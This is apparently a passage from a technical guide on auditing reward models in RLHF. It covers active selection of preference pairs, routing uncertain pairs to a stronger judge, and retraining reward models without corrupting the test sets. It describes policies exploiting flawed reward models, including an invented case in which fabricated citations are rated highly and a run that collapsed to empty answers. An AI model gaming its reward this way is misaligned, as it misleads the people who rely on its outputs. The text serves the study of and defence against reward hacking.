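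### Selection rules and the errors they miss

Most selection rules come from research on improving models. An auditor can also use them to look for flaws, but each one misses some kind of reward error.

| Rule | What it selects | Errors it tends to find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Pairs that several reward models rank differently | Mistakes peculiar to one reward model | Mistakes that all of them share |
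| Near-ties | Pairs with almost equal scores | Wrong order among similar answers | Confident mistakes |
| Information gain | Pairs unlike those already labelled | Mistakes on unfamiliar prompts or answers | Mistakes learned from biased labels |
| Optimistic sampling | Answers that might be very good, given the uncertainty in their scores | Overrated answers with uncertain scores | Good answers with confidently low scores |
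| High proxy reward | Answers with the highest scores | Overrated answers, even if every reward model overrates them | Underrated answers |

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used ensemble disagreement to choose what to label when training simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The researchers generated many pairs of clips, had each reward model in an ensemble predict the preferred clip, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this rule a crude approximation and reported that in some tasks performance was worse than with random selection.

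Later work on simulated robots found gains of varying size. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement scored 41.6, against 34.2 for random selection, on a running task that began with 50 labelled pairs. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial pairs, probably too few to train a useful ensemble, and with 100, which were nearly enough to train a good reward model without any selection. *LEMUR* (2026) selected the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed and improved only modestly on random selection. Using longer clips helped much more.

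For language models, Gleave and Irving found no benefit from disagreement in training reward models, as described earlier.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for labelling pairs whose ranking is in doubt. Suppose the true score difference of one pair lies between 1 and 5, and that of another between −0.2 and 0.3. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair, because the order of the first is already clear. Classical experimental designs favour the first because its range is wider. With the same number of labels, Zhao and Jun's method trained more accurate reward models than earlier methods did.

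Near-ties have two drawbacks for an auditor. Misranking them does little harm, because the two answers are about equally good. The labels are also nearly random. If the true score difference is 0.1, people prefer the better answer 52.5% of the time, so it would take about 1,500 labels on that one pair to establish which answer is better.

**Information gain.** *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) selects both the prompt and the pair of answers about which the existing labels give the least information. The paper justifies this with a constructed case in which one prompt among N differs from all the others. A learner trained on labels for T randomly chosen prompts will probably never see that prompt, and will rank its answers wrongly with a probability of at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, that probability is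 at least 98%.

The result depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. Average accuracy would lose only 0.01 points. Information gain is therefore a reasonable way to look for rare failures, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to estimate overall accuracy better.

**Optimistic sampling** favours answers whose true quality might be high. If an answer scores 2 with an uncertainty of 3, it could be worth 5, so it ranks ahead of an answer that scores 3 with no uncertainty. Labelling the answer shows either that it is good or that it was overrated. Finding overrated answers is useful to an auditor because training moves the policy towards high scores.

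**High proxy reward.** Selecting the highest-scoring answers requires no estimate of uncertainty. Scores for different prompts are not directly comparable, so each answer's score should be compared with the average for its prompt. In the hypothetical example of fabricated citations, a pool of 10,000 pairs from the starting policy would contain about 20 flawed answers, which would have the highest scores in the pool. Someone who read those answers would find the flaw before training began, whereas a random audit could easily miss it.

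### Studies in which selection saved labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving in labels. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter policy and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers. A reward model with 100 small heads predicted the preferred answer in every possible pair, and the team labelled the pair with the most varied predictions. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, this rule picked "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the least varied predictions was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which a labeller could hardly tell apart.

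Asghari and colleagues trained a policy with fewer than 20,000 labels that did as well as one trained on 200,000 labels by the standard offline method. They also project a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

Selecting which answers to label accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The new method also kept sampling answers from the current policy, while the offline method took all of its answers from the starting policy. In addition, the new method added a small constant to the training signal, which stopped the policy from collapsing. The project's own online version is a fairer baseline for judging selection, because it had both of these features but labelled two random answers out of the 16. That version did much better than offline training, and selection improved the results further.

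In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules more directly. They collected answers from 30 open models, used each rule to pick one pair per prompt, and had a large language model label the pairs. They then trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each dataset. The table shows improvements over the starting model. They treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

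| Selection rule | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that might each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Likely best against likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Always a 32B model's answer against a 0.6B model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

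The two rules that favored pairs with a wide gap in quality did best overall. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Selecting for uncertainty alone produced a worse policy than random selection, and the reward model's advantage over one trained on random pairs was within the noise.

Most of the benefit to the policy seems to come from the gap itself. The last rule in the table produced the best policy without using uncertainty estimates or labels, since it assumes the larger model's answer is better. It failed badly for the reward model, which needs more varied examples.

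In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, which marks each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong. The model had several small heads, and they sent a solution for labelling if the heads' average prediction for any step up to the first apparent error was less than 95% confident, or if the heads disagreed by more than a small threshold. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, supplied the labels.

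In a pool of 100,000 solutions, selection matched the result of full labelling while using half the labels. With the same number of labels, it scored 3.3 points higher than random selection on a test of finding the first error. Duan and colleagues then applied the rule to just over a million solutions and skipped 47% of them. Training on 256,000 of the remaining solutions gave better results than training on 256,000 random ones.

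### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection over picking pairs at random. The active method first picked the prompts for which the policy's output was least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO. The labels came from three reward models and from models in the GPT-5 family.

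In tests on prompts about harmful requests, which paired each of three policies with each of four labellers, the active method had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 combinations and random selection in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as the labeller, random selection did better for all three policies, by 85% to 66% for one of them. Each cycle of labelling and training took 180.93 seconds with the active method, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection.

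Active selection helped most clearly in runs that were likely to collapse. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on labels from a reward model called Beaver, random selection lowered the Gemma model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, while active selection left it unchanged. The standard deviation across the three random runs was 15.9 points, which is consistent with one run collapsing and two not. In one collapse that Oh and colleagues followed in detail, the policy gave empty answers to all 16 sampled prompts by step 500, but Beaver still ranked its answers above the starting policy's more than 70% of the time. The stronger starting models collapsed less often and gained less from selection.

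### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the labels trained | Baseline | Labeller | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model, which trained the policy | Offline training on the starting policy's answers | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Under 20,000 against 200,000 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A policy and, separately, a reward model | Random pairs from 30 models | Large language model | 5,000–10,000 against 60,000 |
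| Duan and colleagues | A process reward model | Random solutions | QwQ-32B | 50,000 against 100,000 |
| Oh and colleagues | A policy | Random pairs from the current policy | Reward models and GPT-5 models | About 10,000 in each run |

The choice of baseline explains part of the conflict, since random pairs from the current policy are much harder to beat than old pairs from the starting policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are already so relevant that almost any pair is useful for training. Asghari and colleagues' results support this, as their online baseline did far better than offline training with random pairs.

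The choice of outputs also depends on whether the labels will train a reward model or train the policy directly, as in DPO. A reward model has to rank all kinds of answers, so it can learn from pairs it is uncertain about. DPO seems to work best on pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Melikidze and colleagues found that selecting for uncertainty was at least as good as random selection for the reward model but clearly worse for the policy.

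The rules also differed. Oh and colleagues tested only one, and its second step favours pairs with a large implied difference in reward, so their result is not evidence about disagreement among reward models. Asghari and colleagues used a rule very close to the one that Christiano and colleagues found harmful in some tasks. It may have worked better for Asghari and colleagues because they trained 100 heads on many more labels.

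None of the four studies used human labels, and people often disagree on the pairs that an uncertainty rule selects. But human labels would weaken the objection about time, because 64 labels at $0.67 each cost about $43, and three extra minutes of computation would hardly matter next to that.

A selection rule can also appear to work because of some other property of the pairs it selects. Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing disagreement selection with a random sample of the same size from the same pool. They add that the prompts with the most disagreement may be longer, and their answers more likely to be cut off, so a second control should match answer length. A third should match the answers' initial scores, to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of training on difficult examples.

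All these studies measured how good the trained models became. None tested whether selecting which outputs to label gives a more precise estimate of a reward model's accuracy, so an auditor can't assume from them that selection will cut the number of labels needed tenfold.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A team can also use the same kind of selection to correct rewards while the policy trains. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compare two answers directly. Its final layer also estimated how unlike the training data each pair was, as a measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was below a threshold, they used the reward model's comparison. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, compared the answers instead.

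They routed a pair to the stronger judge only if its unfamiliarity to the reward model passed a threshold, because such a pair may be easy for a judge trained on far more data. They didn't route pairs just for being difficult, since a stronger judge can't settle which answer is better when people are evenly split.

On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 91.6% accuracy, while sending the same number chosen at random gave 89.1%. The uncertain pairs took longer to judge, so the whole test took 609 seconds, compared with 541 for random selection. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 took 1,113 seconds.

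Xu and colleagues then trained policies on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. They tested the policies on several benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, where the starting policy won 24.5% of its comparisons.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate, uncertain pairs routed | Arena-Hard win rate, random pairs routed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 6–7% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
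| 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| 17–18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Routing the largest share of pairs took 21,363 calls to the judge, while judging every pair would have taken about 117,000. The gain over no routing was a modest 1.7 points, reported without error bars. Two of the three policies with random routing did worse than the policy with no routing, even though they had help from a better judge. This could be due to chance or to the way the judge's verdicts were combined with the reward model's scores. The verdicts entered training as near-certainties, so they may have outweighed the reward model's milder scores for the other answers to the same prompt.

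Routing produces thousands of comparisons between the reward model and a stronger judge, but using them as an audit would make the reward model look less accurate than it is, because they cover only its most uncertain pairs. Weighting can't correct this, since pairs below the uncertainty threshold have no chance of reaching the judge. If the team also sent the judge a random 1% of those pairs, weighting would give a valid estimate of how often the reward model agrees with the judge. The team would still need human labels to find out where the judge is wrong. With routing in place, the audit should cover the combined system as well as the reward model, because the policy trains on rewards from both the reward model and the judge.

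### A random core and a targeted part

For most audits, the safest plan is to label a random sample for the estimate and a smaller, deliberately chosen set to look for flaws. With a pool of 10,000 pairs from the current checkpoint, it could work like this:

1. Draw 323 pairs at random. These form the core, and the reported accuracy comes from them alone.
2. Choose another 100 pairs from the rest of the pool. For example, 40 could contain the answers that score furthest above the average for their prompts, 40 could be the pairs on which reward models disagree most, and 20 could come from prompts unlike those in the preference data.
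3. Shuffle the two sets together, so that labellers can't tell which pairs someone picked on purpose.
4. Read the targeted pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly and describe any flaw they have in common. Don't report an accuracy for this set.
5. Look for each flaw in the core to see how common it is. If none of the 323 core pairs has it, it probably affects fewer than 1% of pairs.

The numbers in the second step are only a starting point. High-scoring outputs should get a large share of the labels because training makes high-scoring mistakes more common, and because selecting by high score can reveal mistakes that every reward model shares. Near-ties get no separate share because the core already includes some and mistakes on them matter least.

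The targeted part helps find a flaw while it is still rare. It increases the number of labels by 31% but barely improves the precision of the estimate, because the 100 chosen pairs are only 1% of the pool. Even if the reward model ranked all of them wrongly, its accuracy on the whole pool would fall by only one point.

The team can also use the core to judge whether each targeting rule is useful. If the reward model misranks 30% of the core and 50% of the pairs chosen for disagreement, the rule is finding extra mistakes, although the team should check that long answers in the core don't have the same error rate. If, at several checkpoints, a rule finds mistakes no more often than the core does and finds no new kinds of mistake, its labels would be better used to enlarge the core.

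## Updating the reward model and keeping the measurement valid

If an audit finds that accuracy has fallen, the obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's current answers. Doing this repeatedly is also the test, suggested earlier, of whether lost accuracy causes overoptimisation. However, every update changes the model that the audits measure, and that change is easy to mistake for progress.

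### What an update changes

A retrained reward model puts its scores on a new scale. Suppose the old version gives 500 fixed answers an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the new version gives the same answers an average of −3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward curve will drop at the update even though the policy is no worse. A new score of −2.0 is two standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 5.0 on the old scale. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) proves that this kind of standardisation makes two reward models identical if they differ only by a shift and a positive multiple. The conversion should use the same fixed answers throughout the run, because standardising each checkpoint's scores separately would set every average to zero and hide any improvement. Pairwise accuracy needs no conversion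 because it depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher.

The new scale also affects training. In this example the new scores are a quarter as far apart, so an unchanged KL penalty becomes four times as strong relative to the reward. PPO's value function was also trained to predict the old scores, so Ackermann and colleagues reset it whenever they changed the reward model. Retraining the reward model every 100,000 training samples gave them better results than retraining more often, perhaps because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

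A team can't measure a reward model's accuracy on the labels used to train it, because retraining fits the model to those labels, including their errors. A new version might rank 90% of its training pairs correctly but only 70% of fresh pairs from the same policy. The test pairs should also come from prompts that don't appear in training, which holding back pairs at random doesn't guarantee. If the team uses test labels to choose among reward models, it needs new labels to measure the accuracy of the one it picks, because the highest score tends to be too high. For example, if ten versions all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent mistakes, the best score on 323 pairs will average about 74%.

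An update can also repair accuracy on current answers while damaging it on earlier ones, as in these invented results:

| Reward model | Pairs from step 0 | Pairs from step 1,000 | Pairs from step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, trained on answers from step 0 | 75% | 62% | |
| Version 2, trained on answers from step 1,000 | 66% | 73% | 64% |
| Version 3, trained on answers from all three steps | 74% | 72% | 72% |

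On-policy accuracy at step 1,000 is 62% for the reward model version that has just been training the policy and 73% for the version that will train it next. Just before each update, the reward model in use ranked fewer than two-thirds of the policy's pairs correctly. A team that tests only after each update would miss this, because it would report 75%, 73% and 72% and conclude that accuracy hardly changed.

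Version 2's loss on the earliest pairs matters because the policy may produce answers like those again. The policy could return to an old fault that version 2 no longer penalises, or the team could restart training from the starting policy.

Pairs from the current policy alone may also have too little contrast to correct the reward model. In the invented example of fabricated citations, few within-policy pairs at β = 0.5 contain one flawed and one sound answer, while nearly all cross-policy pairs do. New training data should therefore include cross-policy pairs.

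### A rule for test sets

1. Before the run, set aside prompts for testing at random. The policy trains on them as usual, but no version of the reward model ever does. Ten audits with 323 prompts each take 3,230 prompts.
2. At each checkpoint, label within-policy and cross-policy pairs on a fresh batch of these prompts. Test the existing reward model on them before updating it, and report this as the on-policy accuracy for that checkpoint.
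3. Train the new version on other prompts, then test it on the same pairs as the old version.
4. Re-test the new version on the test sets from all past checkpoints. If its accuracy on those sets together has clearly fallen, add older labelled pairs to its training data and retrain it before the policy uses it.
5. If a test set goes into training or helps to choose settings, stop using it as a test.

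Testing both versions of the reward model on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an update corrects 60 of 323 rankings and makes 30 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 9.3 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.7 points. With a separate set of 323 pairs for each version, the interval would be plus or minus 7.2 points.

The decision to accept an update slightly favours versions that scored well on the test pairs by chance. The next checkpoint corrects for this because the accepted version ranks answers to prompts that were not used in the decision.

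Re-testing requires no new labels. If each prompt has three answers, testing ten successive versions of the reward model, each on every test set collected so far, takes about 53,000 scores. Teams that update the reward model almost continuously, as in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, can save a copy at each audit and test that copy.

### New labels in every round

Several large projects have collected new human labels as the policy changed. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI had people rank answers from its best current policy and trained a new reward model on the rankings. Anthropic adopted repeated rounds of labelling the same year because its reward models were poorly calibrated on high-scoring answers, which were rare in their training data. In 2023, Meta repeatedly gathered preferences on answers from the latest version of its Llama 2 chat model and updated the reward model with them.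 In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Shi, Huang and colleagues object that this approach relies too heavily on human labour to scale.

Wolf and colleagues studied the process using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice and the gold model labelled each pair of answers. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels, then used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

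| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, a sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything gave the highest gold reward |
| Reward | Latest reward model, the mean or lowest score from all of them, or a model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models, but the mean and lowest score improved with larger ones |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original starting policy, the last round's policy, or a blend of weights | The original starting policy was most reliable |

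In the first round, the gold reward dropped below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances however the data were combined, provided each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The set-up that kept only the latest round's data is the most informative about whether the shift in outputs causes the harm. Its reward model learned from the same number of labels in round four as in round one, yet the policy did much better. The improvement must have come from the source of the answers, which supports the view that the shift causes much of the harm, though this set-up had only four seeds. Sampling the same number of pairs from all rounds worked slightly better, perhaps because the reward model kept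 more of its accuracy on earlier answers. Using all the data worked better still, but by round four that meant four times as many labels.

The first reward model was also unusually easy to improve because it had learned from only 1,000 comparisons. In the original gold-reward experiments, training on fewer than about 2,000 gave almost no benefit. Since each round added to the earlier data, the second round doubled the dataset, while the fourth enlarged it by only a third. The gains would probably have shrunk even if fresh answers had remained just as useful.

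A better reward model did not always fix an overoptimised policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, overoptimisation in the second round left the policy with little variety in its answers, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Blending weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. A team should therefore keep earlier policy checkpoints as well as earlier test sets.

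Wolf and colleagues tracked average proxy and gold rewards on 2,000 separate prompts every 300 steps, and the gap between them narrowed from round to round. They also compared the two distributions of standardised scores, which can reveal differences that averages hide but doesn't check whether the two scores agree on individual answers. If the gold scores were symmetric around zero and the proxy reversed the sign of each one, the distributions would match exactly while the proxy ranked every pair wrongly. They did not report pairwise accuracy on the current policy's answers.

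Repeatedly retraining the reward model may not converge. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy on it and then retraining it on that policy's answers gives the same reward model. A theorem guarantees that retraining converges steadily to a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO can break this condition because small differences in reward can lead to very different policies.

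### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the reward model without collecting any new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, retrains it on the original pairs and gives more weight to those that have become likelier under the current policy:

weighted loss = average over old pairs of w × (−log P(preferred answer wins))

Here w is the pair's importance weight and P comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. With unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the reward model that best fits preferences on the current policy's answers. The weights matter because a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, so it has to be more accurate on some answers than on others.

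In a two-dimensional demonstration, the policy chose points on a surface with many peaks, and the reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the whole surface. The reward model's pairwise accuracy fell as the policy moved. Retraining with the full weights restored accuracy near the policy, which came close to the best possible reward after three stages.

Language models make the full weights unusable, because a handful of pairs would dominate. In the researchers' error bound, the uncertainty grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a maximum weight of 100 would require roughly 10,000 times as many pairs for the same guarantee. They therefore limited the weights before applying the exponent of 0.001 mentioned earlier:

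[w / (0.9 + 0.1 × w)]^0.001

The fraction inside the brackets is at most 10, and 10^0.001 is 1.0023, so no pair can gain more than about 0.2% in weight, however much more likely it has become. Pairs that have become less likely also keep nearly all of their weight. This preserves the effective sample size but removes almost all of the correction.

Ackermann and colleagues say that for answers of 106 tokens, an exponent of 0.001 roughly averages the probability ratio over tokens. A true geometric average would need an exponent of about 0.009 for one answer or 0.005 for a pair, so 0.001 flattens the weights several times more. When they tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, the policy's win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend.

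The method also changes policy training at each new stage by resetting the value function and optimiser and measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. An ablation on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy tested these changes without retraining the reward model. The gold model scored each policy's summaries against reference summaries.

| Training method | Win rate |
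|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference reset | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Resetting the KL reference alone gains 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the two-stage method and 12.1 for the three-stage method. The reset lets the policy move further from its starting point but doesn't change the reward model's accuracy on any given pair, so most of the gain from either method doesn't require a more accurate reward model.

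Retraining the reward model accounts for at most the remaining 1.1 to 4.2 points, and each figure in the table comes from a single seed. The same two-stage method scored 68.6% here and 74.4% in the test of different exponents, so a difference of 1.1 to 4.2 points could easily be chance. The full method does seem to beat ordinary PPO, averaging 73.6% across three seeds with three stages, compared with 62.9% for PPO.

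The experiments did not include a run that retrained the reward model on the same pairs with equal weights. Even without reweighting, a retrained model can make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model would have to change. Comparing the full method with this run would isolate the effect of the weights. Ackermann and colleagues reported accuracy on current outputs only for the two-dimensional demonstration, where they used the weights in full.

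### Updates without outside labels

Three other methods create new training labels from the policy and the reward model themselves.

In **Mutual-Taught**, Shi and colleagues train the reward model on pairs of answers from the policy before and after a round of DPO, labeling the newer answer in each pair as better. They use the old reward model to select which policy checkpoint to keep and to remove pairs in which the older answer scores much higher. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of ordinary DPO. The updated reward model matched a version of GPT-4o on RewardBench.

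*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes **R2M**, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes while processing an answer. The reward model scores a group of answers to each prompt, and R2M then trains a small part of the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Another term in the loss pushes the scores within a group apart. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and GRPO, R2M reached a 35.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.5% for a frozen reward model and 32.0% for a reward model updated without hidden states.

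**SAVE**, introduced in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds an output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. It treats answers that score above this prediction as good and those below it as bad, discards those close to it, and trains the reward model to tell the good from the bad. Average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and to 76.7% with another. When the policy stayed fixed, the averages were 76.5% and 76.4% respectively, so part of the small gain did not come from updating the policy.

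| Method | Source of the new signal | How the researchers tested the reward model | Accuracy reported on current outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught | The assumption that the newer policy's answer is better | RewardBench | No |
| R2M | The reward model's own top and bottom scores, plus hidden states | 1,024 fixed pairs from UltraFeedback | No |
| SAVE | The reward model's own score compared with its predicted average | Six fixed benchmarks | No |

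R2M's test used preference labels that did not come from the reward model being updated. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with the other. The gain is too large to be sampling error, and the hidden states may well add useful information. But the answers came from UltraFeedback, so the result doesn't show how well the updated model ranks the policy's current outputs.

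### When the policy and reward model drift together

The main objection to these methods is that they can turn a reward model's mistake into its next training label. In the fabricated-citation example, suppose the policy has reached β = 0.5, where almost all its answers are flawed. Mutual-Taught would label the newer answer as better in every pair, and in pairs against the starting policy, about 96% of those labels would be wrong. Its filter would not remove the wrong labels, because the old reward model also scores the flawed answers higher. In any group that contained both kinds of answer, R2M would treat a flawed one as the winner and a sound one as the loser. SAVE would place the flawed answers above the predicted average and the sound ones below it. With all three methods, the reward model would learn to overrate the flaw even more while agreeing better with its own labels.

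The theory behind SAVE assumes that policy training moves towards answers on which the reward model makes larger errors, so Wang and colleagues expect those answers to be informative. They are informative if the labels come from a source other than the reward model, but training on labels derived from the reward model's own scores can reinforce its errors.

The updated reward models improved on outside benchmarks, which is good evidence against a general collapse because improvement would be unlikely if they had simply amplified their mistakes. However, fixed benchmarks contain few of the answers that a policy uses to exploit its reward model. The fine-tuned mathematics verifier described earlier had also improved on a fixed test before the policy learned to exploit it.

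Outside judges also preferred the resulting policies. With SAVE, a fresh policy trained on the improved reward model won 33.9% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 30.2% for ordinary GRPO. These judges don't depend on the training labels, so their verdicts are better evidence than the reward model's own scores. They can still share its biases, and a better policy doesn't prove the reward model ranks that policy's answers accurately.

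Developers can also design the updates to limit drift. R2M freezes most of the reward model, while SAVE discards answers near the predicted average. In one case, two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.469 and 7.719 against a predicted average of 5.375. SAVE labeled both as good, whereas pairing the highest score with the lowest would have trained the reward model to score one lower. Small design choices can determine whether self-training helps or harms. When Wang and colleagues used each group's actual average score instead of the predicted one, average benchmark accuracy fell to about 69%, a drop they detected because they had outside labels to test against.

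Outside labels on current answers are the strongest safeguard. A team can train the reward model on its own labels and still have people label a fresh set of within-policy and cross-policy pairs at each checkpoint, following the rule above. If the reward model's agreement with its own labels rises while its agreement with people's labels falls, the team should stop the run, return to the last policy and reward model that passed the audit, and use outside labels for the next update.
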